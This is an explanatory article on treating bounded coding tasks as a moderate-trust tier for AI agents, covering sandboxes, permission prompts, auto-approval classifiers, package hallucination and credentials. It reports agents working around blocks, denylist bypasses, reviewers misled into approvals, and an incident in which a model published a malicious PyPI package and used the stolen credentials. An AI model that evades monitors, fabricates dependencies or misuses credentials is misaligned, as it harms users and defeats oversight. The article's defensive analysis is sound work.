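# Bounded digital tasks as an intermediate tier of trust for AI agents

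## What bounded digital tasks are and why they are thought to need less trust

A bounded digital task is a computer job that has a defined input, workspace and output, and that affects nothing outside the workspace until someone accepts the result. Examples include fixing a bug in a program and fitting a statistical model to a supplied dataset. AI agents now do a good deal of this work. An agent is a language model that works towards a goal by calling tools in a loop. The model writes a command, other software runs it and returns the output, and the model then writes the next command. A common view is that bounded tasks require less trust in the agent than open-ended work does, because the job limits the damage a badly behaved agent can do.

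### One job, step by step

Suppose a company runs a billing service, a program that calculates what each customer owes and sends the invoices. The company keeps the source code in a repository, a folder whose full history version-control software saves as a series of commits, or recorded sets of changes. The code comes with a test suite, a collection of small programs that call parts of the service with known inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. One test now fails because an invoice with a discount comes out a cent too high. A developer asks an agent to fix the failing test and upgrade a library, a package of outside code that the service uses to handle dates.

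A language model on its own only produces text. It acts through the software around it, called the harness. *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such systems, describes the harness as the layer that supplies a model with tools, memory, permission boundaries, execution loops and feedback. In the billing job, the harness runs the agent's commands in a sandbox, an execution environment that limits which files, network addresses and system privileges a process can use. The sandbox holds a copy of the repository. The agent runs the failing test, reads the error, opens the function that rounds amounts, changes two lines and runs the test again. It then raises the library's version number in a configuration file, installs the new version, runs the whole suite and records the work as a commit. The developer reads the changes and accepts them. No customer's bill changes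 until the new code goes into production, the live system that customers depend on, some time later.

Fu and colleagues call the general pattern a plan–execute–verify loop, and they treat the plan as a kind of contract. A good plan names the relevant files, the conditions that must stay true, the commands that will check the result, the points the work can return to, and the risky operations. These details do much to bound the task. Without them, an agent could satisfy "Get rid of the failing test", a short request with a clear end, by deleting the test.

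### Between answering and acting

A chatbot could suggest the same two-line change, but the change would have no effect until the developer copied it into the file. An agent's command takes effect as soon as the harness runs it, and dozens of commands may run before anyone looks. Each command also depends on the output of the one before, so nobody can review the full sequence in advance.

*Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents* (2026) draws this line between assistive trust, where the human remains the main decision-maker, and delegated trust, where the agent modifies code, runs tools or opens requests to merge a change. The paper also separates process trust, which concerns reliability over repeated rounds of writing and testing, from propagated trust, which concerns products that other people or agents reuse after the session ends. The billing commit starts as a matter of process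 trust but becomes one of propagated trust once the developer merges it, because other code will rely on it for years. The definition of a bounded task covers only the period before the merge.

Open-ended action is the opposite of a bounded task. If the developer had written "bring down billing complaints this quarter", the agent might have reworded invoices, written to customers or changed the refund rules. The task would have had no clear finishing point, the work would not have been confined to a folder, and the effects would have reached people immediately. The billing fix differs in all three ways, and the last matters most, because a person can review the result before it takes effect. Sending an email is digital but not bounded, since nobody can recall the email once the recipient has read it. Length and difficulty also don't determine whether a task is bounded. Rewriting the entire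 billing service in another programming language might take weeks and remain bounded throughout.

Ordinary users seem to make a similar distinction. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) had twenty students use OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent, on five tasks. When it drafted emails, their trust was lowest (a mean rating of 3.10) and their wish to approve its actions was highest (4.65). In no other task did the wish for approval exceed trust. The students used the same agent throughout, so the difference came from the task. The sample was small, the overall effect of task on trust was modest, and users' comfort is a poor measure of safety. Still, the result is consistent with people granting trust task by task.

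*I hope we don't do to trust what advertising has done to love* (2026) gives a stricter definition. A bounded agentic system may plan, delegate and act, but someone must fix in advance what it can see, which tools it can use, what it can affect and when it stops. It may not call new tools, open new workflows or give another agent wider permissions. Systems that may exceed such limits under explicit governance rules form a separate class. By this standard, a billing agent that downloads an unlisted utility to help with the upgrade is no longer bounded, even if the utility is harmless and the upgrade works.

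### The argument from four assurances

The case for asking only moderate alignment of the agent rests on four premises, which correspond to four assurances about the job.

1. Confinement: the effects of the agent's work stay inside the workspace until someone accepts the result.
2. Checkability: the person who accepts the result can see its faults.
3. Reversibility: people can undo, at small cost, a fault that they accepted by mistake.
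4. Restraint: the agent does not leave the task, either by widening it or by working around its limits.

On this view, flaws in an agent's character do little harm when its task is bounded. Even if the agent were careless, or indifferent to whether customers pay the right amount, the worst result would be a patch that the developer rejects or later reverses.

The argument is appealing because nobody knows how to build an AI system whose aims and judgement people could rely on in unforeseen situations. If the argument holds, familiar software engineering tools such as sandboxes, tests and version control can make up for this across a large and profitable range of work.

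The safeguards also compound. Suppose review catches nine faults in ten, and a rollback, which returns the system to an earlier recorded state, fully repairs nine in ten of the faults that review misses. One fault in a hundred then does lasting damage. This assumes that the two safeguards fail independently, which may be roughly true for honest mistakes, since a slip in a rounding function is not especially likely to occur where the reviewer isn't looking. But an agent that introduced a fault on purpose would tend to put it where the reviewer would miss it.

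Restraint therefore matters more than its place at the end of the list suggests. It is also a trait of the agent, whereas confinement, checkability and reversibility are mostly features of its environment. The argument reduces the need to trust the agent's character to a modest level but does not remove it, and its defenders have to say what trust is still required.

### Moderate alignment as observable conduct

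Moderate alignment means that the agent reliably follows instructions, keeps to the task, stops when blocked and reports truthfully. In the billing job, such an agent upgrades only the library that the developer named. It changes the rounding function and the configuration file but does not redesign the invoice page unasked. If a test needs a database password that the agent does not have, it says so and does not look for one. If the test suite still fails in two places, the agent reports two failures in its closing summary.

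A developer can check all of this against a log. Fu and colleagues use the term "deep telemetry" for logs that capture the arguments of every tool call, permission requests, edited files, command outputs and test results. With such a log, anyone can check the claim that every test passed against the actual test results.

The definition does not require sound judgement on open-ended matters, such as whether the discount treats long-standing customers fairly or whether the company ought to refund the extra cents. It also does not cover motive. Two agents with identical logs would count as equally aligned, even if one stopped at the missing password because it respects limits and the other because it did not think of searching the disk. This is a weakness because a log covers only the situations that arose, and the two agents might behave differently on a harder job. The definition is therefore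 safest when future jobs resemble past ones.

### Published schemes for sorting agents

The permission tiers in *Code as Agent Harness* are the closest published scheme to an intermediate level of trust. The read-only tier covers browsing a repository, retrieving information, inspecting code without running it and analysing logs. The sandbox-edit tier adds editing local files, running tests and temporarily installing packages inside an isolated workspace. The full-access tier covers network access, credentials (the passwords, keys and tokens that let their holder act on a service), deployment, publishing packages, destructive file operations and changes to the code's recorded history. Fu and colleagues want human approval to be mandatory for the full-access tier because its consequences can extend beyond the sandbox.

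The tiers differ in how far an action's effects can reach, so a difficult repair in the sandbox needs less permission than a trivial command that deploys it. Most of the billing job belongs in the sandbox-edit tier, but the library upgrade, a very routine task, doesn't fit neatly into one tier. Installing a package counts as sandbox work, but an ordinary installation fetches the package over the network, and network access counts as full access. A company can close this gap by keeping approved packages in a local store, though this is less convenient.

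*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, sorts agents by what is left for the user to do. Applied to the billing job, its five roles look like this:

| Level | Role of the user | The billing job at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The developer does the repair, and the agent offers completions on request |
| 2 | Collaborator | The two share a plan, and the developer can take over the agent's part at any time |
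| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does the work, and asks which rounding rule the developer prefers |
| 4 | Approver | The agent returns only for a missing credential, a blocker or the sign-off on a consequential step |
| 5 | Observer | The agent works alone, and the developer can watch the log or switch everything off |

The essay treats these levels as a choice that developers make, separate from how capable the agent is. It also distinguishes autonomy, the extent to which an agent operates without its user, from agency, the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, which depends on the available tools. An agent with only a calculator can run unsupervised all day, with high autonomy and very little agency. If an agent has many tools but keeps asking for feedback, its agency is high and its autonomy is low. In these terms, the case for bounded tasks is a proposal to restrict agency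 so that agents can be allowed more autonomy.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* partly endorses that trade. It suggests that the risks of the observer level may outweigh the benefits in most cases, but that careful development "may be justified" for agents in a closed environment, such as a sandbox, that keeps their actions from affecting the outside world. It does not specify how closed the environment must be. It also proposes certificates that state the highest level at which an agent may run. A certificate would lapse if the developer added, for instance, a tool that can alter a database. Under that approach, a certificate covers an agent together with its tools and environment, and a task stays in the intermediate tier only while those stay the same.

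### Earlier proposals to limit AI to tasks

The hope of making AI safer by giving it smaller jobs is older than language-model agents. The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished a "genie", which carries out orders, from a "sovereign", which pursues long-term aims on its own initiative. Yudkowsky (2016) later took up the genie as a research programme in *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI*. The aim was an AGI (artificial general intelligence, a system competent across most kinds of problem) that could "paint all cars pink" without then turning everything within its reach into pink cars.

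The difficulty lay in saying what makes a job small. Arbital's *Task (AI goal)*, an entry on a website of explanatory writing about AI alignment, defines a task as a goal that a system can satisfy as fully as possible by optimising a bounded part of space, for a limited time, with a limited amount of effort. It then shows how an innocent errand can fail the definition. An enchanted broomstick has to fill a cauldron before one o'clock, and its utility function, the score it gives to each outcome *o*, is:

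*U*(*o*) = 1 if the cauldron is at least 90% full, and 0 otherwise.

The goal concerns one cauldron and one deadline, and no outcome scores above 1. But suppose the broomstick maximises expected utility, which here equals the probability that the cauldron is full. That probability never quite reaches 1, because the broomstick's cameras or memory might be faulty. One more bucket always raises it slightly, so there is an endless series of plans π₁, π₂, π₃ and so on, each more laborious than the last, with

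E[*U* | π₁] < E[*U* | π₂] < E[*U* | π₃] < …

and the workshop floods. Arbital's remedy is a threshold. If the broomstick accepts any plan with E[*U* | π] ≥ 0.95, it can carry out one such plan and stop. Even then the rule permits a plan that floods the workshop, since it puts no limit on excess effort or on side effects.

Language-model agents do not work by maximising an explicit function of this sort, so the broomstick is more useful as a warning about how people specify jobs than as a forecast of what coding agents will do. Arbital looked for the bound inside the system's goal, whereas in current coding agents much of it is in the harness, outside the model. Fu and colleagues recommend that the loop end when the required checks pass, when further attempts bring no improvement, when the work enters a different risk tier or when a human must review it. The model's own confidence does not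 determine when the loop ends. Software outside the model therefore enforces roughly the threshold that the broomstick lacked.

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, was more optimistic. He argued that very capable AI could take the form of services that each deliver a bounded result with bounded resources, and that no service needs the open-ended goals that make a system seek resources or resist shutdown. In his example, a translation system takes in text, returns a translation and is then finished, even if the work requires extensive knowledge of history or chemistry. He gave two reasons why such services would stay within their tasks. First, developers who optimise a system for one job and try to limit its use of computing resources will remove abilities that the job does not need. Second, developers can control what goes into and out of the system, and a system cannot perform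 a task that depends on information it never received.

The argument from optimisation has become weaker for coding agents because companies build them on general models. The model that repairs a rounding function can also translate a contract or draft a persuasive letter. The argument from boundaries has held up better, since an agent whose sandbox contains no customer records cannot disclose them, whatever else it can do. But this assurance comes from the sandbox, whereas Drexler had hoped that much of it would come from the narrowness of the system itself.

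### The case against a trust level set by the job

Critics of the whole approach hold that a system capable enough to be useful may be dangerous whatever its task. In *Limited AGI* (2017), Yudkowsky accepted that an AI with limited tasks may need only limited powers, and that withholding a power is safer than trusting the system to use it well. But he noted that a system can often derive an ability in one domain from more general abilities. For example, an agent that can find out why an unfamiliar billing service miscounts cents has to read unfamiliar code, form hypotheses and test them, and none of these skills is specific to billing. The website Keep The Future Human sorts AI by three traits of the system itself, which are autonomy, generality and capability. It rates systems with one of these traits as least problematic and those with two as likely to need major efforts to manage. A coding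 agent built on a general model has at least two, even when its task is a small repair.

Another argument concerns persistence. Soares, in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, links success on long projects to "wanting" in a behaviourist sense, which describes what a system does and makes no claim about its inner life. Long projects run into surprises, and a system that finishes them must keep finding its way back to the target. The billing job can require this on a small scale. If the server that hosts the library refuses the download, a useful agent reads the error and tries another address. But if a company rule caused the refusal, the same resourcefulness would lead the agent around the rule, and the agent may see the same error message whether the cause is a rule or a fault.

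To get from persistence to serious danger, this argument needs the further claim that the agent has aims that instructions do not control and tests do not reveal. If the agent instead pursues whatever target its instructions name, the developer can change the target by changing the instructions, and can also instruct the agent to stop if anything refuses it. How far skill at bounded work brings wider abilities with it is a separate, empirical question.

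Both sides can agree that a weak agent in a strong sandbox poses little risk, but they disagree about an agent that can find gaps the sandbox's designers missed. Such an agent stays confined only as long as it refrains from using those gaps, so how much trust a two-line billing fix requires depends on which agent is doing it.

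## Sandboxes, network limits and permission prompts

Confining the agent in the billing job depends on both the harness, which controls whether each command runs, and the operating system, which limits what a running command can access. They provide different kinds of assurance because the operating system applies fixed rules, while the harness often leaves the decision to a person or another AI model.

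### From a command to its result

*Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (Valente, 2026) describes Ark, a small agent built to show how such systems work. Its central loop of tool requests and results is only 18 lines of code. Commercial agents add checks to this loop. When the agent in the billing job tries to install the new date library, the sequence is as follows.

1. The model writes the installation command.
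2. The harness compares the command with its rules. It runs the command, refuses it or asks the developer.
3. Once the command runs, it is a process (a running program) and asks the operating system for files and network connections. The operating system grants or refuses each request.
4. The harness returns the output, including any error message, to the model.

The harness checks the text of a command, while the operating system handles what the program actually does. For example, an installation command may run scripts included in the package, and those scripts may open files not named in the command.

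Some limits exist only as sentences in the system prompt, the standing instructions the harness sends to the model with every request. Early versions of Ark sometimes produced edits to files the model had not read, so Valente added an instruction to read every file before editing it. An instruction like this makes the mistake less likely but cannot rule it out. Ark's list of tools is a firmer limit. The list has five tools, none of which is a general command line, and the harness rejects any request for a tool that is not on it, regardless of what led the model to make it.

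### Files, egress and privilege

Sandboxes differ in how tightly they limit files, network addresses and system privileges. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) built a strict sandbox from standard Linux features.

The sandbox makes the operating system's directories and most of the home directory read-only. The agent can write in the project folder, temporary folders and the harness's own directories, and a write anywhere else fails with an error. The agent can still read everything, so this setting prevents tampering but does not keep anything secret.

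The sandbox sends all outgoing network traffic (egress) through a proxy, an intermediary program that the agent cannot reconfigure. The proxy permits 205 domains, mainly code-hosting sites, package registries and cloud services. For any other domain, it returns a "forbidden" code with no explanation.

The privilege limit makes the agent run as an ordinary user, with no way to gain root (administrator) access. A process with root access could change the firewall or make the read-only directories writable again, so this limit protects the other two. Every program the agent starts inherits all three limits, so the agent cannot escape them by launching a helper.

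File and network limits also depend on each other. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains why using the example of prompt injection, where an agent obeys instructions planted in material it reads. Without network limits, the agent could send out the developer's SSH keys, which give access to other machines. It could also escape the sandbox and regain network access if there were no file limits.

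### Containers and virtual machines

Sandboxes also differ in how much they enclose. The built-in sandbox in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, covers shell commands and the programs they start. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* warns that connected tool servers still run unconstrained on the developer's machine. The agent's file-editing tools also run outside the sandbox, and only permission rules in the harness restrict them.

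A container encloses the whole harness. It gives a group of processes their own view of the files and the network, but they share the host machine's kernel, the core of the operating system. A virtual machine runs a separate kernel. An agent that exploits a flaw in the shared kernel may reach the host directly, while an agent in a virtual machine would also have to break through the layer that simulates the hardware. Micro virtual machines such as Firecracker are slimmed down and start quickly enough for a company to create one per job.

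Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, confirmed four such flaws in the US government's vulnerability database, all since patched. One was in runc, a program that many systems use to run containers. Runc leaked a reference to a directory on the host, which a specially made container could use to reach the host's files. Two others were in older versions of Claude Code, where an untrusted project could run its own code, or send out the user's access keys, before the user had answered the prompt asking whether to trust it.

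Rashidi also describes the 2026 Pwn2Own hacking contest in Berlin, where entrants demonstrated vulnerabilities in the coding agents Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Cursor. The rules excluded attacks that only changed a model's output or that needed an unsafe mode, so a qualifying attack had to cross a security boundary during ordinary use.

### What a sandbox guarantees

A sandbox without such flaws enforces its limits on file access, outbound network traffic and privileges regardless of what the agent intends or how it words a command.

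The guarantee does not cover the quality of the work. A sandbox does not block a patch that undercharges every customer, and the patch takes effect later, on machines where the sandbox no longer applies. Changes to configuration files can also have a delayed effect. Anthropic warns in its documentation that a sandboxed session with write access to certain settings files can leave behind commands or permission rules that apply outside the sandbox the next time the developer starts Claude Code.

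A sandbox controls whether the agent can contact a service, but not what the service does with the request. If the agent has a valid credential, whether supplied by the developer or found on the disk, the service will treat the agent as an authorised user. Anthropic's cloud version of Claude Code addresses this for code hosting by keeping the real credential outside the sandbox. The agent uses a limited substitute credential to send its changes to a proxy. The proxy attaches the real credential only after checking, among other things, that the changes are going to the permitted branch of the repository.

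A list of permitted domains allows more than it appears to. The 205 permitted domains in *Permission Denied* include Amazon's storage service and GitHub's page for sharing snippets, both of which host files uploaded by the general public. When the proxy blocked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, Davidovich and colleagues downloaded identical model files from an Amazon address on the list. They did this to show that a task remained solvable, but data can also leave through permitted addresses. Anthropic's documentation states that this is true of any sandbox that allows outbound traffic. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026), the company revised its designs partly because of failures along permitted outbound paths.

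### Weak rules and untested defences

Rules that check the text of commands have a much poorer record than limits in the operating system. A denylist names commands that an agent may not run, such as the one that deletes files, but a short Python program can delete the same files without that command. Rashidi reports on ShellSieve, a project in which a language model proposed ways around 1,709 denylists from GitHub and a program tested the proposals in a sandbox. Depending on the type of bypass, 69.0% to 98.6% of the lists proved fragile.

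Rashidi's survey covers 39 papers on the security of the layer where agents run commands, published between 2023 and 2026, and sorts them into 17 categories. It traces most of the problems to four root causes:

- Models receive instructions and untrusted material as the same kind of text.
- Systems check a permission once and then rely on it indefinitely.
- Rules state whether an action is permitted, which differs from whether anyone wants it done now.
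- Researchers test defences against attacks that they devised themselves.

The third cause matters most for bounded tasks. If the developer asks for one library upgrade and the agent upgrades five, every action may be within its permissions, in which case a sandbox would not block any of them. Rashidi found no access-control paper that dealt with this problem.

The survey also found that no paper compared sandboxes with permission systems on a shared test, and that none of the proposed defences had been tested against ShellSieve's bypasses. Every enforcement method depended on the policy being written correctly. Rashidi worked alone, did not repeat the experiments and found only one paper in each of eight categories, so some of these gaps may reflect the limits of the search. The denylist result is more reliable because it comes from rules that developers had published.

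### The price of strict limits

Davidovich and colleagues built their sandbox to measure how such limits affect agents' work. They tested 12 combinations of model and harness on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 jobs that agents carry out by typing commands, such as compiling a program or setting up a web server. Each combination attempted each job three times under three policies. The control policy gave the agent root powers, an open network and writable files. The second policy removed only the root powers. The strictest policy, derived from security controls published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), applied all the limits on files, egress and privilege described above. The agents received no warning of the restrictions and encountered them only as error messages.

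Under the strictest policy, success rates fell by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points across all 12 pairs, and the mean cost per task rose by 16.0% to 167.3%. Larger drops in success did not come with larger rises in cost. Grok 4.5, a model from xAI, had the smallest drop in success but the largest rise in cost, from about $46 to $123 for one pass through the 89 tasks. Claude Sonnet 5 had the largest drop in success, while its cost rose by 21.4%.

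Part of the loss was unavoidable because the strictest policy made seven of the 89 jobs impossible by design. Six required the agent to write to a read-only directory, and one required a file available only from a blocked site. The other 82 could still be solved. The benchmark's own solution worked for 50, and the authors wrote a compliant one for the remaining 32. On those 82 jobs, the success rate fell by 2.4 to 13.5 points. The table gives the average outcomes for these jobs across all 12 pairs.

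| Policy | Success | Ran out of time | Wrong solution | Stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 72.5% | 12.0% | 12.8% | 2.4% |
| No root | 66.9% | 14.5% | 15.5% | 2.6% |
| Strictest | 65.1% | 16.4% | 15.5% | 2.7% |

Removing root access accounts for 5.6 of the 7.4 percentage points lost, and all the further restrictions together account for the other 1.8. Most of the loss came from the 32 jobs whose standard solution no longer worked, where success fell from 70.3% to 54.5%. On the other 50, it fell from 73.8% to 71.8%, a difference that could not be distinguished from noise.

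The agents rarely gave up when the sandbox blocked them. For each of two jobs, the researchers ran one pair 100 times under the control policy and 100 times under the strictest, then read all 200 records from the strict runs. The median cost roughly tripled for both jobs, and workarounds accounted for 97% of the increase. When blocked, the agent would, for instance, build its tools from source code or look for substitute data. These workarounds stayed within the policy, and the agent had nobody to ask during the test. They still matter for moderate alignment, which includes stopping when blocked. The agents tended to treat a refusal as an obstacle, and the bare error messages gave them little reason to see it as a rule.

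The study reports the differences between pairs without confidence intervals. Each pair's success rate rests on 267 runs, three per job, so a gap of a few points between two pairs could be chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for all 12 pairs getting worse on both measures. A few of the benchmark's checks also rejected sound work. On one job, agents built a database program in the folder that the task named, but the check looked elsewhere. Broadening the check raised success on that job from 0% to 80.6%, so the headline losses are slightly too large. The study used a single benchmark and was funded by Accomplish AI, which employs the authors. It measured how much the policies hindered the agents, but not how well they stop an attack.

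A company whose agents fail more often and cost more under these limits has a reason to relax them. The most tempting change is to restore root access, which would probably recover most of the lost success. But root access could also let the agent bypass the other limits, unless a layer outside its machine enforces them. A more careful company could run known solutions under its policy beforehand and make narrow exceptions for the jobs that fail.

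Access tends to widen even without such measurements. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) says that a year earlier the company would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, and that such access had since become routine. The company argues that safeguards and training have made failures less likely, but that the damage one failure could do keeps growing.

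### Approval prompts and approval fatigue

The harness can ask the user to approve an action instead of blocking it. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the default was once to ask before every file write and shell command. A long job can then produce dozens of prompts, most of them for harmless commands. Approval fatigue is the tendency to start accepting these prompts without reading them.

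Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) later put the figure at 97%. This does not prove that users are careless, since most of the commands are presumably safe. But users rejected 39% of the plans Claude submitted for approval, so they do object when asked about the work as a whole.

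An experiment in the second of those articles provides better evidence. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding job and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own code and had little to lose, so developers may well do better. The decline is more informative, because it suggests that human review is weakest on the long jobs where companies most want to use agents. It also undermines any calculation that assumes a fixed success rate for review.

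Users also remove the prompts altogether. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Most of these rules covered an interpreter such as Python, which can run almost any instruction, so in practice they allowed nearly everything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission prompts.

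OpenAI found similar habits among its own staff. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes three responses to constant prompts: users switch to full access, write overly broad rules or approve commands they do not understand. A sizeable minority had allowed every command that begins with "python". A strict boundary that interrupts developers too often can therefore protect them less than a looser one they keep switched on.

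A well-chosen sandbox reduces the number of permission prompts, because the harness does not need to ask about commands that cannot reach anything important. In Anthropic's internal use in 2025, sandboxing cut the number of prompts by 84%. OpenAI's *Auto-review*, a guide for Codex users, advises adjusting the sandbox boundary first if too many routine actions need review.

### Automatic approval

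Both companies now offer a second model as the reviewer. In Claude Code's auto mode, the harness immediately allows read-only tools and edits inside the project folder. A classifier, a model that permits or blocks actions, examines everything else, including shell commands and web requests. It sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot persuade it to make a bad decision. When it blocks an action, the agent tries a safer approach. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the harness goes back to asking the user.

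The classifier blocked 89% of the commands that the 1,053 testers saw. It did somewhat worse on 52 real cases in which Claude had attempted something dangerous while trying to help, missing 17% of them. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a request to "clean up" a proposed change does not clearly authorise the agent to overwrite the shared history. Anthropic says that auto mode is no substitute for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure. But the classifier compared favourably enough with actual users for the company to make auto mode the default on its individual and team plans from August 2026.

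OpenAI's version, Auto-review, reviews actions only when Codex asks to leave its sandbox. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions from inside the company, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and denied seven. After the denials, the agent found a safer way to continue in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three. The reviewer's 99% approval rate is higher than that of Claude Code's users, which is another reason not to treat a high rate as proof of inattention.

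In the same sample of ordinary work, about one action in 14 needed something outside the sandbox, and nearly all of those went ahead. For such actions, confinement depends on the reviewer's judgement, which Trębacz and colleagues warn against treating as a guarantee. In tests, people and automated attacks misled the reviewer into approving commands. The reviewer caught 90.3% of a separate set of artificial cases in which an agent overstepped its instructions. It is less useful against an agent that conceals its aims, because such an agent could make a harmful request look routine or do damage inside the sandbox, where the reviewer does not check actions.

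## Packages, credentials and production access

The agent can't finish the billing job inside a sealed sandbox, because it needs a network to upgrade the library. *Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026) describes an almost identical job, in which an agent fixes a failing test, upgrades a dependency and opens a request to merge the change. That agent needs a network to install packages and reach its model, credentials for the model and often for the code host, and a way to hand back its work, and it could do harm through any of these. The billing job also requires credentials for the library if it sits on a private server, and production access if the rounding fault appears only on real invoices.

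### What happens during an installation

To upgrade the date library, the agent runs a package manager, a program that fetches outside code. The package manager reads the library's name and version from the project's manifest, the file that lists the packages the project uses. It then requests the library from a registry, an online store of packages such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. The date library may depend on other packages, which may have dependencies of their own, so one request can bring in dozens of packages that the developer never named.

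Disabling a package's installation scripts only delays the risk, because the next test run loads the package and executes its code. Either way, the code runs with the agent's permissions.

Often nobody involved knows who wrote that code. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) reports that anyone with an email address can upload a package to PyPI or npm, and that neither registry reviews first-time uploads. Human developers have dealt with this for years, but an agent may choose, install and run a package within seconds, without a person reading its name.

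### Invented and hijacked names

Language models sometimes name packages that do not exist. This is usually harmless, because the registry returns an error and the agent tries something else. But if an attacker has already registered the invented name, the installation succeeds and nothing looks wrong. Security researchers call this attack slopsquatting, a term that *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026) traces to Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation. Typosquatting, an older trick, relies on a developer's typing errors. In dependency confusion, a public package has the same name as a company's internal one, and the package manager fetches the public one by mistake.

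Churilov measured how often current models invent package names. Five models released between October 2025 and March 2026 each answered about 40,000 programming questions. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they mentioned did not exist at the time, about the same as for the best commercial models of 2024. All five models invented 104 of the same names, so an attacker who registered one of them could reach users of several companies' products.

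Attackers have made limited use of this so far. Within six months, someone had registered only about 1% of the invented names. A list of some of the names was accidentally public during that time, but those names were registered no faster than the rest. Still, at least 23 of the names had hosted malware that the registries later removed, and one acquired malware after the test. The study counted names in written answers and did not follow agents through installations, so it does not measure how often an agent would end up running malware.

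Small models invent packages much more often. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), which compares eight models, puts the average share of invented packages at 47.9% for a small Qwen model and 27.6% for a larger one. A company that runs a small model on its own machines to keep its code private may therefore face more of this risk than one that uses a leading commercial model.

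Real package names can be hijacked too. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (2026) describes tests in which agents that followed a project's setup instructions installed a hijacked package. The models that avoided it did so to prevent version conflicts, not because they were suspicious.

### Pinned versions and approved registries

A pin fixes the exact version of a package that a project uses. It often includes a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file's contents, and the package manager rejects any file whose fingerprint differs. Pinning keeps the project on the same code even if an attacker takes over the library and publishes a malicious release. However, the pinned code may have been unsafe from the start. Pinning also gives no protection when the agent upgrades a package by replacing the old pin with a new one, which is part of the billing job.

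Pinning also has a drawback, because old versions accumulate known security flaws. *YUL* (2026) cites research in which 81.5% of the systems studied kept outdated dependencies. The paper presents a tool that blocks stale versions when a coding agent tries to write them into the manifest, before any installation command runs. Other tools act at installation and block packages listed in a malware database, so they stop only malware that someone has already found and listed.

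An approved registry is a stronger control. The company keeps its own store of reviewed packages and blocks the agent from every other source. If the agent invents a package name, the installation fails even if an attacker has registered that name publicly, because outsiders cannot add packages to the company's store. This protection depends on how well the company reviews packages, and it slows the work because the agent has to stop and ask whenever it needs a package that isn't in the store. For the billing job, which needs one well-known library, the delay would be small.

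### Publishing a package

An agent with access to a package registry may also be able to upload code. Publishing a bad package puts more people at risk than installing one, because the danger extends beyond the agent's own workspace to anybody who installs the package. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes Claude Mythos 5 publishing such a package during a test.

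Mythos 5 was doing a capture-the-flag exercise in which it had to break into a fictional company's systems and retrieve a hidden piece of information. It was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, where it ran on 15 real systems in the hour or so before PyPI's security systems removed it. One was a scanner at a security company that routinely installs new packages to check them for malware. The package sent out the security company's credentials, which Mythos 5 then used to get further into that company's infrastructure. In September, the journalist Hakan (2026) reported in a newsletter, *Edition 14*, that an outside researcher had independently identified the package.

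Anthropic first judged the incident to be closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, largely because the model had repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation. On 9 September, Anthropic revised that judgement and attributed the behaviour to biased reasoning, in which the model explained away evidence that the internet was real, and to recklessness in pursuing the task. Its researchers had rerun parts of the episode with clearer signs that the surroundings were real. The model became more willing to acknowledge possible harm but generally carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs based on the model's own statements.

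The case is weaker evidence about ordinary coding than its severity suggests. The task itself was a cyberattack, the released model's safeguards were off, and Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely when nobody has asked for an attack. The tendency also varies between models. In a simulated replication, Mythos 5 took severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

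But confinement is needed whatever the model's motives were. PyPI could remove the package from its site but could not undo what the package had already done on other people's machines. Withholding a publishing credential would not have been enough either, because the model opened its own account. For a job like the billing upgrade, the sandbox needs to allow downloads and block uploads. A company registry that serves packages but does not accept uploads does both, provided the agent cannot reach any other registry.

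### Tokens and what they permit

Suppose the date library is on a private server that requires a credential. An agent without one can report that it is blocked. It could also write a fake version of the library that makes the tests pass, or search the disk for someone else's credential. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) studies agents working on custom repositories whose dependencies they cannot obtain, for instance because they lack the credentials for a download. A correct setup is then impossible, and the only honest result is to report that.

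Supplying the credential solves this problem but creates another, because most services issue bearer tokens, strings of characters that work for whoever presents them. The service checks whether the token is valid and covers the requested action, but not who is presenting it or why.

A token's scope is the set of actions it permits and the resources it covers, which may not match the task the user authorised. For example, a developer may give an agent a token to download one library, but if the token also permits publishing, the agent can replace that library for every team in the company.

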